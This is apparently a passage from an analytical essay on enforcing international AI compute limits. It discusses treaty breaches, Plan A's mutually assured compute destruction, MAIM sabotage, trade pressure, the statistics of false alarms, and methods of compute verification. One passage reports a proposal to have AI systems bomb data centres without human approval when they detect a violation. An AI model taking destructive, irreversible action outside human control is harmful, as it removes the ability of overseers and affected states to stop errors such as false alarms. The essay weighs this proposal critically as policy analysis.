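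The rivals can reasonably ignore a rise at the first review, because their estimates are uncertain and an apparent rise of 10 per cent could be an error. By the tenth review, the run is at 2.6 times the limit, and even an estimate that may be wrong by 15 per cent is enough to show a breach. The rivals' mistake is to compare each run with the previous one instead of with the limit.

Silence about a breach may also weaken a government's legal position. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about a treaty's meaning. If a party had trained above the limit for years and no one had objected, it could argue that the others had accepted its way of counting compute. The argument might fail, but a government can weaken it by recording an objection to each breach, even if it takes no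 other action.

SALT II shows how a treaty's rules can delay a response to a breach. Each side could develop one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can deliver). But the difference didn't count as a violation until the twelfth test. According to Wallop, in 1983 the Soviet Union had tested a second new missile only three times, although its throw-weight differed from that of any similar Soviet missile by more than 200 per cent. He noted that a modern missile might be ready for use after twelve tests. An AI agreement that required several reviews before anyone could declare a breach might likewise let a developer finish training first.

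### Who decides under Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan includes an unusually severe way to keep breaches from going unanswered. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the violator's data centres, and would expect to lose its own in return. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

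Much of the criticism concerns the people who would have to use these powers. In *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, John Jerome accepts that the monitoring would expose most cheating. But he argues that officials would still have to decide whether an anomaly was an accounting error or part of a covert project, and that they might prefer the comfortable explanation. He points out that in the plan's own appendix on failures, the monitoring works but the people in charge dismiss the alarms. Jerome drafted the essay with AI systems and uses it to promote Algorism, his own ethical framework, which would have officials commit in advance to truthfulness and responsibility. That commitment would probably not help if an official sincerely believed the anomaly was an accounting error.

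The blogger 1a3orn objects, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. 1a3orn contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch. In AI, the equivalent signal might come from a panel of quarrelling experts, which would make any threat that depended on it less believable.

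One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited suggestions for a better one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War. They could probably clear up an accounting error within hours. But they would also have the most to lose if the agreement failed, and Wallop thought officials in that position were slow to report a violation.

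Davidson's objection is more damaging, because it applies even when everyone agrees that a breach has occurred. Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking under nuclear deterrence, would under Plan A discourage the injured country from destroying the cheat's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American computing power and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Forethought adds that the destruction would leave China weaker relative to the United States than before. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. If only the reserves that both countries hold outside the arrangement survived, the American share would be 80 per cent and China's 8 per cent.

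Both countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, or the country that cheated could soon rebuild. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy, so a president would have to destroy most of his own country's physical economy to punish a rival. Davidson thinks a leader would do this only if he remained convinced that a fast race carried an unacceptable risk of losing control of AI. That conviction may not last, because presidents and public opinion change.

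*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that the data centres are placed near the rival to make destroying them an easier choice. If they were further away, they would be harder to attack, and both sides might not bother. Near the rival, their owner couldn't defend them and would blow them up as it left, so nobody would need to drop a bomb. This reduces the military effort of responding, but the economic loss is the same wherever the data centres are. The co-author also estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that such a slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

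### Fixing the response in advance

If leaders can't be trusted to respond after a breach, the parties could agree on the response in advance. The "continue" messages show how this might work. Under an ordinary treaty, a breach goes unanswered when a government can't decide what to do. If chips stop unless a rival renews its approval, and the system sends that approval only when the latest count is within the limit, a breach leads to a penalty even when the rival's government is undecided, and no leader has to propose one publicly.

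The rule would also have to measure compute against the original limit. In the earlier example, a penalty at 15 per cent above that limit would apply at the second review, when the party reached 21 per cent. A cheat could still stay just under 15 per cent, but it couldn't add another 14 per cent each quarter. If better algorithms made the limit obsolete, the parties could agree on a new one, which would become the baseline.

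As computing power accumulates, Davidson suggests going further by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a more general argument for AI enforcement, that it could help a rising state bind its future self so that a declining state could believe its promises.

Automatic penalties can also punish a country for a breach that never happened. Suppose the monitoring system wrongly reports a breach in 1 per cent of a country's quarterly reviews. With two countries under review, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 55 per cent. A human official might recognise the error, but an automatic system would already have acted. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns of rapid destruction during a false alarm and says that vulnerable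 data centres could tempt a frightened government to strike first. He also notes that both sides would still have to trust the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Automation wouldn't solve this, because the parties would have to agree on those standards before they switched the system on.

Automating only reversible penalties would be safer. If a false alarm shut down a tenth of a country's chips for a week, the country would lose some money but could restart them, which it couldn't do with a data centre that its rival had bombed. However, a state attempting a breakout might secretly disable the locks on its chips first, as Davidson fears. The mild penalty would then do nothing, and a president would again have to decide whether to order the severe one.

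## The case for coercion outside the agreement

Matching a breach has two weaknesses. If the violator is several months ahead, a state that restarts its own training only after discovering the breach may never catch up. And if the training is dangerous, a second forbidden run adds to the danger. Some strategists therefore want to disable the violator's programme or cut off something it needs. Disabling the programme could leave the violator with less than the 1.0 it gets from a race in the earlier payoff table, and the other state would not have to train anything dangerous itself.

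The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this kind of force as a last resort. The best-known proposal for using such force doesn't require a treaty.

### Disabling a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

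*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no major power will stand by while a rival builds AI that could dominate it, and that each will sabotage any project that comes close. If each side knows this about the other, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate, allow some transparency into data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. If no country can build superintelligence alone, each has a reason to negotiate the terms on which anyone builds it, so MAIM could lead to a compute limit as well as enforce one.

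The response would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar sequence and adds attacks on the chip supply chain. It also notes that these steps might never be necessary, because the threat alone could lead states to restrain their own developers.

According to the same work, a state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears that the rival will either gain a strategic advantage or lose control of its AI. A state that feared domination might stop if it received a share of the technology, but one that feared loss of control would want the project to end regardless of who benefited.

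A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can carry out the threat. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise one trigger in particular, which is AI taking over AI research so that each generation builds a better one with little human involvement. A government would probably need a source inside the developer, or access to its internal systems, to see that happening.

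The target mostly loses time. If an attack destroys a third of the chips in a cluster at the start of a 100-day training run, the run takes 150 days. If the attack comes later, the developer can resume from a saved copy of the half-trained model. It can also repair the damage, spread its chips over more sites, or attack the other side's data centres.

Since the proposal appeared, no government seems to have been publicly reported sabotaging a rival's leading AI developer. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because no one may yet have made the kind of bid that would provoke an attack, and a successful covert attack could look like a software fault.

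### Throttling trade

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) proposes a less violent form of pressure. It came out in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Salib and Goldstein think China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to bring China into a deal that binds both countries.

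The payoff table shows why a threat might be necessary. If American developers slow down, China gains 0.7 by carrying on, so throttling would have to reduce its payoff by at least that much to remove that incentive.

Schelling called this kind of threat compellence because it is meant to make a rival act, whereas deterrence is meant to keep a rival from acting. Compellence works only if the rival also believes the pressure will end once it complies. If Beijing expected the throttling to continue after it signed, it would gain nothing by signing.

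Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with getting a deal, but a government could use the same pressure to answer a breach, most obviously by withholding advanced chips and the tools to make them. Washington would need good evidence of a breach to justify the cost to its own exporters and to persuade its allies to join. It could act on weaker evidence than it would need for an air strike, because it could lift an embargo if it was wrong. The trigger might be a training run estimated to be far above the limit, or a refusal to admit inspectors.

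An embargo stops a violator from getting new chips but leaves it with the ones it has, which would probably be enough to finish any run already under way. Cutting off the computing power it rents abroad would take effect sooner. Even so, restricting access to computing power is better suited to a slow violation, in which the violator needs several more generations of chips, than to a breakout.

China might reply with export controls, as it did in April 2025, when it answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements used in products such as magnets. It announced wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year after the two presidents met in South Korea. In the critique of *AI 2040* discussed earlier, 1a3orn says that China produces more electrical transformers and power plants than the United States. American data centres need transformers and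 a great deal of electricity, so a trade war over AI could slow developers in both countries. That would probably bother a president who had promised economic growth from AI, though supporters of a slowdown might not mind.

Coercion can also produce a signatory that gains little from mutual restraint and so has little to fear from a return to racing, like the reluctant signatory in the earlier example. If China signed mainly to escape throttling, Washington would have to remain able and willing to throttle China for as long as it wanted compliance.

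### Keeping new data centres within reach

Under Plan A, each country would agree in advance to build its data centres where its rival could reach and disable them. TheZvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes the plan's mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under MAIM a state has to find its own way to disable its rival's data centres.

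*AI 2040* needs this arrangement because it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while factories keep making chips. Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought uses the plan's own estimates, under which total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the pause collapsed, the race that followed could therefore be more dangerous than the one the pause had prevented.

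Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapses, he wants both sides to end up roughly where they stood before it, which means destroying the data centres built since. So the plan puts those data centres in Mongolia and Canada, within the rival's reach.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes a deal in which the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. Each would then move nearly all of its existing chips to licensed sites that the other could audit, though a small share would remain untraced. Destruction would follow if either side detected that the other had broken the deal.

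Davidson expects a violator to copy its most valuable work, its models and research, out of its new data centres before its rival destroys them. That would give it a head start when both sides rebuilt. The violator might also send troops to defend the sites, so he suggests barring each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

A third major AI power would make the arrangement harder to run. If Europe caught up, it would presumably have to place some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer disable all of Europe's new computing power alone, so it would have to trust China to disable the rest. Davidson points out that China and Europe could instead cheat together.

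Either country might also use its power over the other's data centres when neither had cheated. In 1a3orn's example, China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, so China could destroy the American data centres, lose its own in return, and still come out ahead. American leaders who foresaw this might refuse the deal. The temptation would shrink if the plan worked as intended, because China's share of the world's chips would grow, giving it more to lose.

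Davidson leans towards stopping the growth in computing power, so that there is less to destroy, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of that plan's authors, accepts that a version that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce. A reply below the post defends the original design on the grounds that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects.

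### Whom to blame and where to draw the line

Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, so A may misjudge whether B sabotaged one. A may blame its own engineers for B's secret sabotage and start again without learning anything about B's resolve, or it may blame B for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Engineers in Iran reportedly made something like the first mistake, spending months looking for faulty parts while the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging their uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet delayed the programme, but sabotage can't deter another attempt if the victim mistakes it for bad luck.

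B could partly solve this problem by telling A privately that it was responsible. A would then know why the run had failed, and its leaders would face less public pressure to retaliate than if B had announced the attack. But this would reveal B's access to A's systems, and A would try to cut off that access. A private message also wouldn't help if B was innocent, since A would have little reason to believe a denial.

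A separate problem is deciding what deserves an attack. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state threatens a rival that is still building something, so it has to decide how much building is too much. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) makes a related objection.

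In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the point at which AI takes over AI research is a poor red line, because outsiders may not recognise it and it may come too late for them to act. States would need a line that is earlier and easier to see. A cap on training operations, like the one in the treaty that Abecassis later drafted with Scher and others, comes closer to meeting both conditions. But it would also be easier to cross by accident, so a state could be attacked over an accounting error.

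Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their main defence is that even if MAIM is imperfect, its critics have to say what would work better against a state that refuses to stop. Supporters can also point out that a vague red line may still deter, because a cautious rival will stay well short of it. But a rival in a hurry could assume that one more step was safe.

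### Dispersal and the pressure to strike early

A developer that expects an attack can spread its chips over many sites, protect them better or hide some of them. These measures would make training slower and more expensive, so the threat would do some good even if nobody carried it out. But they would also make a later attack less likely to succeed, which gives the other side a reason to attack sooner.

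Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A's new project is a breakout. B would lose 100 from a successful breakout, in whatever units it uses to compare outcomes. If B attacked the project, A would retaliate whether or not B was right, and B would lose 20. An attack today has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. It would reduce B's expected loss from a breakout by 0.4 × 0.8 × 100, or 32, for a net gain of 12 after retaliation.

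B could instead wait six months. Assume that by then it will know for certain what the project is, and that a breakout will not yet have succeeded. It would attack only if A was guilty. The value of waiting depends on how well A has protected the project in the meantime:

| Chance that an attack succeeds in six months | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting for proof |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 24 |
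| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 30% | 12 | 4 |

B should wait if the project will be as vulnerable in six months as it is today, but if an attack's chance of success will fall to 30 per cent, B does better to attack now, even though it thinks A is probably innocent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that B can attack too early without being reckless or biased.

*To MAIM or not to MAIM* argues that MAIM is unrealistic and that the race to develop AI increases the incentive for a first strike on a competitor's infrastructure. It recommends making AI systems harder to disable. In the example, if A had already done this and an attack today had a 30 per cent chance of success, the attack would be worth −8 to B, and B would leave the project alone. The danger is greatest while A is still strengthening its defences, because B can see that an attack will soon be less likely to succeed.

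Plan A avoids that period by keeping data centres permanently easy to destroy, as in the first row of the table. Each side can then wait for proof, provided it arrives before the breakout succeeds. This is an advantage over MAIM, and it partly answers the concern that a frightened government would be tempted to strike first if data centres were vulnerable.

None of this helps if the dangerous work no longer needs a large data centre. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked how any deal could stay stable if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments could both use that method in secret, and neither would have a large data centre to threaten on the other side. The deal would then hold only if each government feared losing control of the system enough not to run it, even in secret.

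### What retaliation could cost

In the example, retaliation caused a fixed loss of 20, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could lead to anything from a reciprocal cyberattack to a war between nuclear powers. Suppose B thinks an attack carries a 5 per cent chance of a war in which it would lose 1,000. The expected loss is 50, which is more than the 32 that B would save by attacking when it is only 40 per cent sure of a breach. B would then attack only on much stronger evidence, and A might count on B's restraint.

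Supporters of MAIM would answer that a state can begin with milder steps and that remote data centres would keep casualties low. The draft treaty's parties also promise not to retaliate against measured action. But a mild attack may delay the violator by only a few weeks, so the attacker has to repeat it or do something worse. After the first attack, the target will probably work out how the attacker got in and block that route, so later attacks may have to be more severe to have the same effect.

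Some retaliation might even achieve what a compute limit was meant to achieve. If A answers sabotage by sabotaging B's largest project, both countries slow down. But this would be a poor substitute for an agreement. Neither side would know when the attacks would stop, and the damage could spread to power grids or to computers not used for training. The side with better cyber capabilities might also decide that continued sabotage served it better than a limit on both.

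Trade penalties are less likely to start a war, but they give the violator more time. A government might therefore begin with an embargo and keep sabotage in reserve. The problem in the table would then recur, because the violator, alerted by the embargo, could protect its data centres before a more serious attack.

### What players did in war games

Researchers can't test these threats on real governments, so some have used role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2024) draws on 43 sessions over four years of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and technology companies as AI advances. The facilitators report that players repeatedly made international agreements and that their robustness repeatedly came into question. They also found that races were destabilising and that cybersecurity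 played a critical part.

These findings come from the facilitators' experience of the games, not from an experiment. The groups didn't all face the same breach and evidence, so the games can't show how often players would query a violation, match it or resort to sabotage. People also take risks in a game that they might not take in office, and an embargo in a game doesn't harm a real economy.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. In the scenario, China steals a leading American model, and the US president responds by ordering cyberattacks on China's main AI developer. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a heavily secured site. The exercises informed the scenario, but the project's writers chose its events, so it isn't a record of what players did.

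No published game appears to have presented many groups of players with the same breach of an AI compute limit while varying the strength of the evidence or the available responses. Such a game could at least test the above example's prediction that players will attack on weaker evidence if they know their rival's data centres will soon be harder to reach.

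## Telling a breach from a false alarm

How a government should respond to a suspected breach depends on how likely it thinks the breach is to be real. The sabotage example assumed a 40 per cent chance that a rival's project was a breakout. A real government would have to estimate that chance from satellite pictures, power readings, intelligence reports and the rival's own records, any of which can be misleading.

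### What one alarm is worth

Suppose A reviews the evidence about B's compliance every quarter. B exceeds the compute limit in 5 per cent of quarters. A's monitoring detects 90 per cent of these breaches, but it also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the quarters in which B complies. Only about one in three alarms is therefore correct, although officials might assume that nine in ten are.

Over 1,000 quarters, B breaches in 50, and 45 of those breaches set off an alarm. B complies in the other 950, and 95 of those quarters produce a false alarm. So only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are real.

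A second alarm from an independent source raises the chance of a breach by much more than the first. On average, the second source would confirm 40.5 of the 45 real alarms but repeat only 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so the chance of a breach would rise to 81 per cent. A third independent alarm would raise it to 97 per cent. If the second source raises no alarm, the chance falls back to 5 per cent, its level before the first alarm.

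Better monitoring helps mainly by reducing false alarms. If A's system caught 99 per cent of breaches instead of 90, a single alarm would still mean only a 34 per cent chance of a breach. Keeping detection at 90 per cent but halving the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would raise that chance to 49 per cent.

The chance that an alarm indicates a breach also depends on how often A expects B to cheat. An official who thinks B breaches in 20 per cent of quarters should put the chance of a breach after one alarm at 69 per cent, while a colleague who thinks the rate is 1 per cent should put it at 8 per cent. They could agree completely about the monitoring system and still disagree about what to do. Since there is no record of breaches of an AI treaty, neither could easily prove the other wrong.

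### How sure a government needs to be

Suppose A gains 4 by responding to a real breach, because B returns to the limit, and loses 2 by responding to a false alarm, because B may retaliate against an undeserved punishment. In either case, A also loses 0.5 in trade or effort. If *p* is the chance that the breach is real, A's expected gain from responding is 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 0.5, which is positive when *p* is above 2.5/6, or about 42 per cent. A should therefore hold back after one alarm and respond after two independent ones.

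If responding takes 3 from A's payoff instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to 5/6, or 83 per cent. Even two independent alarms are then not quite enough, so A does nothing although it thinks B is probably guilty. This may explain why some breaches go unanswered, and a government in this position would gain more from better evidence than from more resolve.

A milder response needs less evidence. Suppose that asking for an inspection brings A a net gain of 0.9 if the breach is real and a net loss of 0.3 if it isn't. A should ask whenever the chance of a breach is above 25 per cent, and one alarm is enough to raise it that high. The inspection may provide the second piece of evidence that A needs before it does anything harsher.

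### Alarms that share a mistake

The second alarm raises the chance of a breach to 81 per cent only if the two sources make their mistakes independently, meaning that when B has complied, a false alarm from the first doesn't make one from the second more likely. Two agencies that study the same satellite picture or rely on the same informant don't meet this condition.

If the second source repeated 80 per cent of the first one's false alarms and 95 per cent of its real ones, it would confirm 76 of the 95 false alarms and about 43 of the 45 real ones. The chance of a breach when both sources raised an alarm would then be only 36 per cent.

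| Evidence | Chance of a breach | Respond at a cost of 0.5? | Respond at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 32% | No | No |
| Two alarms that share most errors | 36% | No | No |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | Yes | No |
| Three independent alarms | 97% | Yes | Yes |

Officials may not notice that their sources share an error, especially if the error is in an assumption everyone uses to interpret the readings. The United States had this problem for years when judging whether the Soviet Union was obeying a limit on nuclear tests.

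### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The number was a political choice. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left it to the American and Soviet leaders and expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons. Both countries observed the limit for years before they ratified the treaty.

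American analysts had to estimate the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from P waves, the fastest seismic waves, whose strength seismographs thousands of kilometres away recorded as a magnitude. To convert a magnitude into a yield, analysts needed explosions for which they knew both. They had these for the Nevada test site because the US government had published the yields of enough of its own tests.

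But an explosion of the same size produces stronger P waves at the Soviet sites than in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs more of the waves' energy than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attribute overestimates of Soviet yields and incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to account properly for such differences.

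Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small difference in magnitude means a large difference in estimated yield. On a typical conversion curve, doubling the yield adds about 0.24 to the magnitude. If the geology of the Soviet site added 0.24, an analyst using the Nevada curve would estimate a 150-kiloton test at 300 kilotons. If it added 0.4, the estimate would be about 470 kilotons. More seismographs wouldn't correct this, since distant stations would all record the stronger waves.

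The estimates also had a random error. Carter administration officials put the uncertainty at almost a factor of two in either direction. Suppose 95 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, and a country carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons. About half would appear to exceed the limit, and there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one would appear to exceed 300 kilotons. Averaging the 20 estimates would reduce the random error to about 17 per cent but would not reduce a geological bias.

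In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct its estimates of Soviet test yields for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents this as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, since tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. It adds that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The Soviet Union might have been exploiting the correction. Or it might have first tested below the limit and then moved up to it, and the correction was still too small, so compliant tests looked too large. P waves alone couldn't show which was true, because the dispute was over how to estimate yield from them.

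President Reagan's compliance report of January 1984 called several Soviet tests a "likely violation", though it acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. Senator McClure counted at least 15 suspect tests, but if the yield estimates all relied on the same conversion from seismic magnitude, they were closer to one piece of evidence than to 15, because an error in the conversion would affect every estimate.

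Surface waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers, provided a better check. The hot rock beneath Nevada affects them less, so estimates based on them are subject to different errors. Seismologists used them to calculate the yields of the larger Soviet tests up to 1982, relying on explosions that had released little natural strain in the surrounding rock. The seven largest had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing right up to the limit.

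The two governments renegotiated the treaty's verification rules between 1982 and 1990. Van der Vink and Paine say American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in US monitoring and then called it a fatal flaw in seismic methods. The uncertainty was real, but it didn't show that the Soviet Union had cheated or that the treaty was useless. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, treated the accuracy of yield estimates as a technical question and Soviet compliance as part of a wider political debate. Even an estimate that was off by a factor of two might be tolerable if a 300-kiloton test would bring no great military advantage.

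In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. American scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the Soviet bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. This gave them a yield estimate that didn't depend on the rock deep beneath the site, which they could use to check how they converted seismic readings into yields. The method couldn't directly measure the earlier tests that had caused the dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these Joint Verification Experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990. The new rules provided for seismic monitoring of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, as well as measurements of the shock wave.

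### How inspectors would check an AI limit

A compute limit would also have a conversion problem, because real training runs achieve only part of a chip's maximum speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 in 30 days. If A's inspectors learn from American companies that developers typically achieve 50 per cent of the maximum, they would estimate a run of 1.3 × 10^24 operations, well over the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. But if B's engineers achieve only 35 per cent, the true total is 0.9 × 10^24, and B has complied. Satellite images and power readings could both lead to this mistake if analysts used the same assumption to interpret them.

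Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides auditors' work into confirming that the chips they can see are doing what their owner claims and confirming that there are no others they can't see. He is writing about companies, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make much the same division for states.

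Inspectors could begin with the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists chips' speed, memory and connections among the things inspectors can measure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather follow chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

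The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted required states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a cheat could have used thousands of smaller, unregistered clusters connected over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By its estimate, this would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. The cheat would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, and any of those technicians might reveal the run. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the cost is less certain than the fact that more sites are harder to hide.

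An operator could keep a record of every job its chips ran, and inspectors could check whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 40 per cent of maximum speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or just over 3 per cent of the total. The operator would have to account for about 97 per cent of the time to rule out one such run.

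The operator could also falsify the records. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of jobs to check that the results match, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code. They could also compare the records with the power the chips used or the data that passed between the chips. Baker and colleagues say that the equipment to measure these could be added to existing data centres, but that analysts still need ways to detect jobs designed to fool it.

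Hardware attestation would use evidence from the chips themselves, which can sign messages with a secret key to confirm their location or the software they are running. Servers around the world would check a chip's location by timing its replies. However, a state that extracted the key could forge the messages, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government with physical access to them.

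Another approach limits what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but a very slow connection to anything outside it. A group could still answer customers' questions, but it couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code, but they would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

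| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are still there | Usable now, if the host grants access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites or falsified records | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Records of every job | What the operator says the chips did | Companies could start now, but thorough checks are only proposed |
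| Re-running sampled jobs | Whether the records are true | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Activity missing from the records | Needs more research and testing |
| Hardware attestation | A chip's location or software | Basic features exist, but states might defeat them |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't train a large model together | Proposed, using modified versions of existing technology |

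Checking a testing limit partly means confirming that the released model is the one that was tested, since a developer could submit one model for testing and release another. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Such proof would catch a developer that changed a model after testing it, but it wouldn't show that the test had measured the right dangers. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

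Researchers disagree about how soon verification could support a treaty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an urgent agreement, because inspectors with enough access can often do without special technology. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for secret work and insist on protecting it, which rules out much of the access that Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

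Some newer designs are meant to avoid relying on a rival's chips. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes sending all of a data centre's traffic through a checkpoint. The operator would then have to show that randomly chosen outputs matched what a permitted computation would produce from the recorded inputs. Limiting the unexplained information in the outputs would leave less room to smuggle out the results of a forbidden run. This is still a proposal. In 2026 the think tank IFP was recommending that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre and fund research into verification, which suggests the tools were not ready.

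### An audit with a 6 per cent error

Companies could try a version of this before any treaty exists. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to report how they divide their computing power. A company would log every job and sort them into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't, such as serving customers or research purely on safety. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the results. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of computing power it uses for advancing capabilities from 66 per cent to 20 per cent.

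Dean and Larsen think this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under that pressure. The system is still a proposal, and the figure does not come from a trial. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

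A 6 per cent error may be small enough for one limit and much too large for another. If it means 6 per cent of the company's total computing power, a company that reported a 20 per cent share for capabilities might be using 26 per cent. This would be a large overshoot but still far below 66 per cent, so the audit could show that the company had slowed down considerably. But in the data centre with 10,000 chips, 6 per cent of 90 days' computing would be enough for almost two runs of 10^24 operations, so the same audit couldn't show that a state had obeyed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

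The 6 per cent also doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an honest company, so it can't replace the 10 per cent false-alarm rate in the earlier example. That rate would depend partly on the threshold the auditor chose. If it accused only companies that appeared to exceed 26 per cent, it would seldom accuse an honest company using 20 per cent, but it would also miss most of those using 25 per cent.

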